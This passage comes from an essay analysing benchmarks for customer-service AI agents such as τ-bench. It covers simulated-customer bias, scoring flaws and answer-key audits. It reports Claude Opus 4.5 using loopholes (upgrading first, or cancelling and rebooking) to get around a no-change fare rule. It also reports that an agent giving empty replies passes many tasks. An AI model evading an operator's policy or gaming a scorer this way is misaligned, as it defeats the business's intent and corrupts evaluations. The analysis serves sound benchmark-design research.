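The simulated average of 50% nearly matches the result for the first group but is more than ten points too high for the second. A benchmark with one kind of simulated customer would produce the higher figure and would not show that the agent serves some people worse. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 participants, so the 19-point gap there is uncertain, but the overall difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

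The cause is less clear. The agent made the right kind of call with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for the other group. It may have misunderstood the AAVE speakers' wording, or they may have given it different information. Both groups wrote messages of about the same length and took about the same number of turns.

Among participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

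### Parents deciding whether to pay

The participants in both human role-play studies had assigned goals, so none of them could decide that they didn't want the product after all. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied conversations with people who were free to make that decision. They were parents looking for a partner for their adult child, and they were talking to the AI sales agent of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of the 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

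Chen stopped each conversation at up to three points and gave a language model the conversation so far and the parent's profile. The model then wrote the parent's next message. A second model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The bias is the simulated message's score minus the real one's.

With Claude as the simulator, the average bias was 0.09 steps for parents who eventually paid and 0.40 for those who didn't. Simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5% of their messages, compared with 25.1% for real ones, and seemed to be considering the purchase in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. For example, where one parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. The share of messages in the deciding step was 4.3% for both, so the simulator didn't add purchases.

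The difference was greatest after a sales pitch, when real parents considered the purchase in 45.3% of their replies and simulated parents in 75.2%. A company that tuned its sales agent on these simulated parents would greatly overestimate how well pitching works, and the agent would learn to put more pressure on people who want to be left alone.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, brief or impatient. Its average bias fell from 0.24 steps to −0.04, but the gap between buyers and non-buyers barely changed. Simulated non-buyers now seemed slightly too keen, and simulated buyers too reluctant. Chen concludes that the simulator still doesn't identify which users should lose interest, and that prompting doesn't solve the problem.

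That conclusion is too strong, because even an ideal simulator would show a gap of this kind. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far, but one is about to write "Busy" and never pay, while the other is about to ask the price and buy. The transcript doesn't show what each parent wants, so the best the simulator can do is produce each reply half of the time. Its replies will then seem too eager compared with the first parent's and too reluctant compared with the second's. The average bias is better evidence of a fault in the simulator, and the new instruction worked on that measure.

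Chen's study doesn't quite test whether simulated customers walk away. It compared messages only where the real parent had replied, so it never captures a parent who stops answering, and the simulator always had to write something. No person checked the labels in bulk, although a second model from another company found a similar pattern. The setting is also unusual, because parents were negotiating for their children in a culture where people often refuse indirectly.

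Even so, the result also matters outside sales. A traveller who sees the available fares may decide not to go, and a good agent should make that easy. τ-bench's simulated customers stop when they have dealt with the goal in their instructions, so an agent never meets a customer who no longer wants what they came for. Payment records show a decision not to buy, but they can't show whether the parents who paid were glad they did.

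### What simulators are still good for

Despite their own results, Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. For example, comparing ten agents on 165 tasks, with eight attempts at each, would take 13,200 conversations. At Gemma 31B's price in the study by Jain and Sandhu, the simulated customers would cost about $230. Seshadri and colleagues expected their participants to spend 35 to 40 minutes on four tasks. At that rate, people would need about 2,000 hours.

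A biased simulator can still rank agents correctly if it shifts all their scores equally, for example by making each one 14 points higher than it would be with people. Neither of the two role-play studies can confirm that simulators do this, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators kept roughly the same order of realism. But they collected no new human conversations, so the result provides little evidence about whether agents would keep their order.

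Simulated users may change how agents rank, because a simulator that gives all its information without being asked favours agents that are bad at asking questions. Simulators may also give some agents more favourable feedback than others. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested this second effect by making a simulated user favour one chosen agent in its feedback. This bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three existing sets of tests for simulators failed to detect it.

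Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. The number of human conversations needed depends on how close the agents' success rates are. If two agents succeed about 65% of the time and differ by 10 percentage points, roughly 180 conversations with each would be enough to make the difference statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A 3-point difference would require about 2,000 with each.

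## Where the automatic score and the customer's interest disagree

Running more conversations gives a more precise estimate of an agent's success rate, but it doesn't correct the errors of a scoring program that accepts wrong results. When the right response is to leave the database unchanged, τ-bench's database comparison often can't distinguish a good refusal from no response.

### An agent that never replies

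Some of τ-bench's customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, recognise the problem and refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that returns only empty replies also leaves the database unchanged. It passes 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored slightly lower on the airline tasks, at 35%.

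The silent agent passes the same 19 tasks on every attempt, so its pass^8 is also 38%. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, which covers the original 50 tasks, lists 26 results for models released in 2025, and 13 of them are below 38%.

Passing the 19 tasks that require no change, which make up 38 points of the score, is some evidence of restraint, because an agent that tries to help can fail them by giving in to a persistent customer. But these tasks can also raise an agent's score well above its success rate on the rest. An agent that scores 70% and passes all 19 has solved only 16 of the other 31, or 52%.

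Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways a benchmark can fail. It lacks task validity if an agent can pass without the ability the task is supposed to test, as the silent agent does without knowing any ticket rules. It lacks outcome validity if the score doesn't show whether the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with task validity and seven had problems with outcome validity.

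τ-bench also has a weakness in how it checks the facts that an agent must tell the customer. For one airline task and about four shop tasks, these facts are text copied directly from the database, and the program only checks that the text appears somewhere in the agent's messages. An agent that pasted the whole database into the chat would pass.

### Mistakes in the answer key

An agent can also do the right thing and be scored as failing. In *SABER*, a study for Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and shop task. They estimate that faults in the tasks limited scores to about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer might want to pay with "the credit card" when she has two on file and the answer key accepts only one.

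In one airline task, the customer's flight was delayed, but he doesn't want to change or cancel his reservation. The policy allows the agent to compensate him with a certificate only after a change or cancellation. The original answer key nevertheless required the agent to send him a certificate for $150. Cuadron and colleagues removed this action and left only the lookups, which reversed the rewards:

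| What the agent does | Reward before the correction | Reward after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends the $150 certificate | 1 | 0 |
| Checks the booking and declines | 0 | 1 |
| Never replies | 0 | 1 |

The new answer follows the policy, but it also lets the silent agent pass another task. At least two other corrections to the airline tasks had the same effect. Four had the opposite effect, because the original key required no change and the corrected key required one.

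One of those four is doubtful. The customer says someone already approved his cancellation by phone. The original key had the agent look up his reservation and leave it unchanged, while the corrected key has the agent cancel it. But Cuadron and colleagues write in their notes on another task that the agent must confirm a reservation is eligible before cancelling it. A customer's account of a phone call doesn't confirm that, so the original answer seems safer. An audit can remove clear errors, but some of its corrections replace one person's reading of the policy with another's.

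The audit led to more than 75 corrections to the airline, shop and banking tasks in τ³-bench. The project page by Yao and colleagues lists wrong actions, unclear instructions, impossible constraints and missing instructions for what to do when the first plan fails. Princeton HAL simply dropped the faulty airline tasks. Its page on the remaining 26, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, mentions tasks that were impossible because they referred to past dates.

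Correcting the tasks can change which model looks best. Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the airline tasks before and after their corrections, averaging three runs:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last on the original tasks to first on the corrected ones. The gaps on the original tasks are small enough to be due to chance, but its 20-point lead over Qwen3 on the corrected ones probably isn't. The faults in the original tasks had hidden a large difference between the two models.

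Other audits have had less effect on rankings. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line. Their corrections raised scores by up to 12 points but left the order of 19 agents almost unchanged.

Even with a correct answer key, a score can mislead if the agent has seen the answers. On December 8, 2025, Princeton's HAL withdrew the results of one agent on its leaderboard because the file of worked examples the agent used contained examples from the test. Comparing databases can't reveal such a leak, because a copied solution produces the same final data as one the agent worked out. An agent that has seen how a customer's request ends may also have no need to ask her what she wants.

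### Upgrade first, then change the flight

The best-known disagreement with τ-bench's scoring comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025). In a τ²-bench task, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to postpone the flights by two days. The policy forbids changing flights on such a ticket but lets every passenger change cabin. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore proposed upgrading the ticket to a higher cabin and then changing the flights, which the policy allows after the upgrade. The benchmark's expected response was a refusal, so the attempt scored as a failure.

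The announcement calls this solution "insightful (and legitimate)". It adds that in other contexts, a clever way around a constraint could count as reward hacking, which means satisfying a rule or objective in a way its author didn't intend.

Anthropic is more critical in the model's system card, the technical report on its abilities and safety. It describes the result as "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and lists two loopholes. Besides upgrading first, the model sometimes cancelled the reservation and made a new booking, on the grounds that this wasn't a modification. Sympathy seemed to contribute, since the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking" when a simulated customer had to move flights after a death in the family. Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, and the behaviour persisted across several versions during its development.

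Anthropic also made its own corrections to the airline tasks to address the loopholes and other faults. Before the corrections, Opus 4.5 and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 both scored 70%. Afterwards, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%. The loopholes account for only part of that change.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5*, defends the model's behaviour as good service. He reports that human representatives have done the same for him, and argues that a company that dislikes the result should fix its rule. He expects the model would obey an explicit instruction to follow the spirit of the rules. The customer also pays for the upgrade, so the airline is selling a more flexible ticket at its usual price.

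An agent that read the benchmark's own materials would have some reason to conclude that the airline doesn't mind such workarounds. In Yao and colleagues' flight-change example, the agent offers to cancel the basic economy ticket and book a new one, which is the first of the two loopholes Anthropic describes. In one of their corrections, Cuadron and colleagues say the airline's policy is to upgrade a basic economy ticket before changing the flight.

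The workaround could be called evasion because an airline charges less for basic economy in return for the passenger giving up the right to make changes. If the agent gets around the restriction for anyone with a sympathetic reason, the restriction means very little. This argument is strongest for a version of the second loophole in which the agent downgrades the passenger again after changing the flights. If the airline refunds the fare difference, the passenger gets the flexibility of a more expensive ticket at the basic economy price. It's hard to believe that the airline intended that. If the customer keeps the upgrade and pays for it, the workaround seems better described as good service, unless the airline has said otherwise.

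Both readings depend on what the airline wants, which the agent can't find out. The policy is in effect a request from the company, and it can be underspecified like a customer's request for "a better flight". τ-bench gives the agent a customer who can answer questions, but nobody who can explain what the airline meant. In a real business, asking a manager would be worthwhile, because one answer would settle the matter for every later customer.

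Anthropic tested something close to this by rewriting the policy to say it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. The model then stopped using the loopholes. This is good evidence that Opus 4.5 follows the airline's intent when the policy states it, but weaker evidence about how well it infers intent the policy leaves out. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

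### Other ways to judge the same attempts

A designer could replace the single correct database with a longer list of accepted outcomes, or use a different judge. These are the verdicts each method would probably give on three of the attempts described above, assuming a corrected answer key:

| Judge | Never replies to a forbidden request | Sends the $150 certificate against policy | Upgrades, then changes the flight |
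| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One correct database | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Several accepted databases | Pass | Fail | Pass, if the author thought of it |
| A language model that reads the conversation and the policy | Fail | Fail | Depends on the model |
| The customer | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Cuadron and colleagues added lists of acceptable solutions to many tasks. In one shop task, the original answer key accepted a cancellation only if the agent recorded the reason as "no longer needed". The corrected key also accepts "ordered by mistake". This is a clear improvement, and scoring remains automatic. Some of the other lists only allow the same calls in a different order. These matter less, because a comparison of final databases already ignores the order of calls unless it changes the data.

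But the task's author still has to foresee every good solution, and nobody had foreseen the upgrade. A longer list of accepted outcomes also makes it easier to pass by luck. One corrected airline task accepts a booking with either no checked bags or three free ones, so an agent that never asks about luggage will pass no matter how many bags the customer is bringing.

Designers can test the scoring program by giving it deliberately altered solutions. *Veritas* (2026) does this systematically, including for 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions. Of these, 34 still met every requirement of their tasks, and the other ten had a fault that the tests missed. Checks like these can find a program that is too lenient, but they are less likely to reveal a good solution that nobody has imagined.

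Requiring the agent to explain its refusal would catch an agent that refuses silently, but the scoring program would have to recognise an explanation, and searching for particular words is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues warn about negation, for instance. If an agent told Mei Davis that an exchange would *not* save her $41.64, the message would still contain the required figure.

Some rules are easier to check from the log, such as whether the customer agreed before the agent changed anything. This check would catch an agent that returned Mei's water bottle without waiting for a yes. Cuadron and colleagues offer some evidence that asking first also prevents mistakes. They had the agent describe each change and ask the customer to confirm it. Together with a filter that removed less relevant parts of the conversation, this raised Qwen3's score on the corrected airline tasks from 58.0% to 68.7%.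 Only about one action in six changes any data, so the agent asks fairly few extra questions. However, the simulated customer is probably more careful than a real one, who might confirm a change without reading it.

A strict confirmation rule could also score good conversations as failures. A customer who says at the start "cancel it, whatever it costs" may not want the agent to ask her again.

The UK Government's Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-to-run tests, includes a version of τ²-bench in which a language model judges whether the agent met some goals written in ordinary language. Such a judge can accept solutions the task's author didn't foresee and detect unexplained refusals. But it can also make the same mistake as the database comparison. Zhu and colleagues found that the model judge in WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, accepted an empty reply as correct on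 tasks that had no answer.

Even a careful model would have to take a side on the upgrade. When Mowshowitz asked several models about it, Opus 4.5 found the decision difficult but leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline. His informal poll gives little evidence of how often each model would reach the same verdict. But if a benchmark used one of these models as its judge, Opus 4.5 could score 1 or 0 depending on which model was chosen.

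A customer's rating can reflect things that no database contains, such as whether the agent wasted her time or whether she still wants the flight it booked. But customers don't see every mistake, and Zhou and colleagues found that their participants reported success about as often after a reward of 0 as after a reward of 1. A customer also has no reason to protect the airline, so the man who received $150 against the policy would presumably rate the agent highly. Judging his case fairly would require a second rating from someone who represents the company, which would add to the expense and wouldn't always agree with his.

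A reasonable compromise would be to keep the database comparison for clear errors, such as cancelling the wrong reservation, and have people review the attempts where the customer's verdict differs from the automatic score. Human review would be too slow for every test run, but it would show which tasks have a questionable answer key. It wouldn't catch errors that both the customer and the program miss.

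None of these methods solves the problem of choices that the customer hasn't made yet. In another task that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, a customer asks for the second-cheapest flight, and two options fit the description. They changed the answer key to accept both, which is fair to the agent but gives it no reason to ask which one the customer would prefer. Writing a preference into the customer's instructions would give the agent a reason to ask, but the customer would already have chosen. Either correction would make the score more objective without testing whether the agent can help someone decide.
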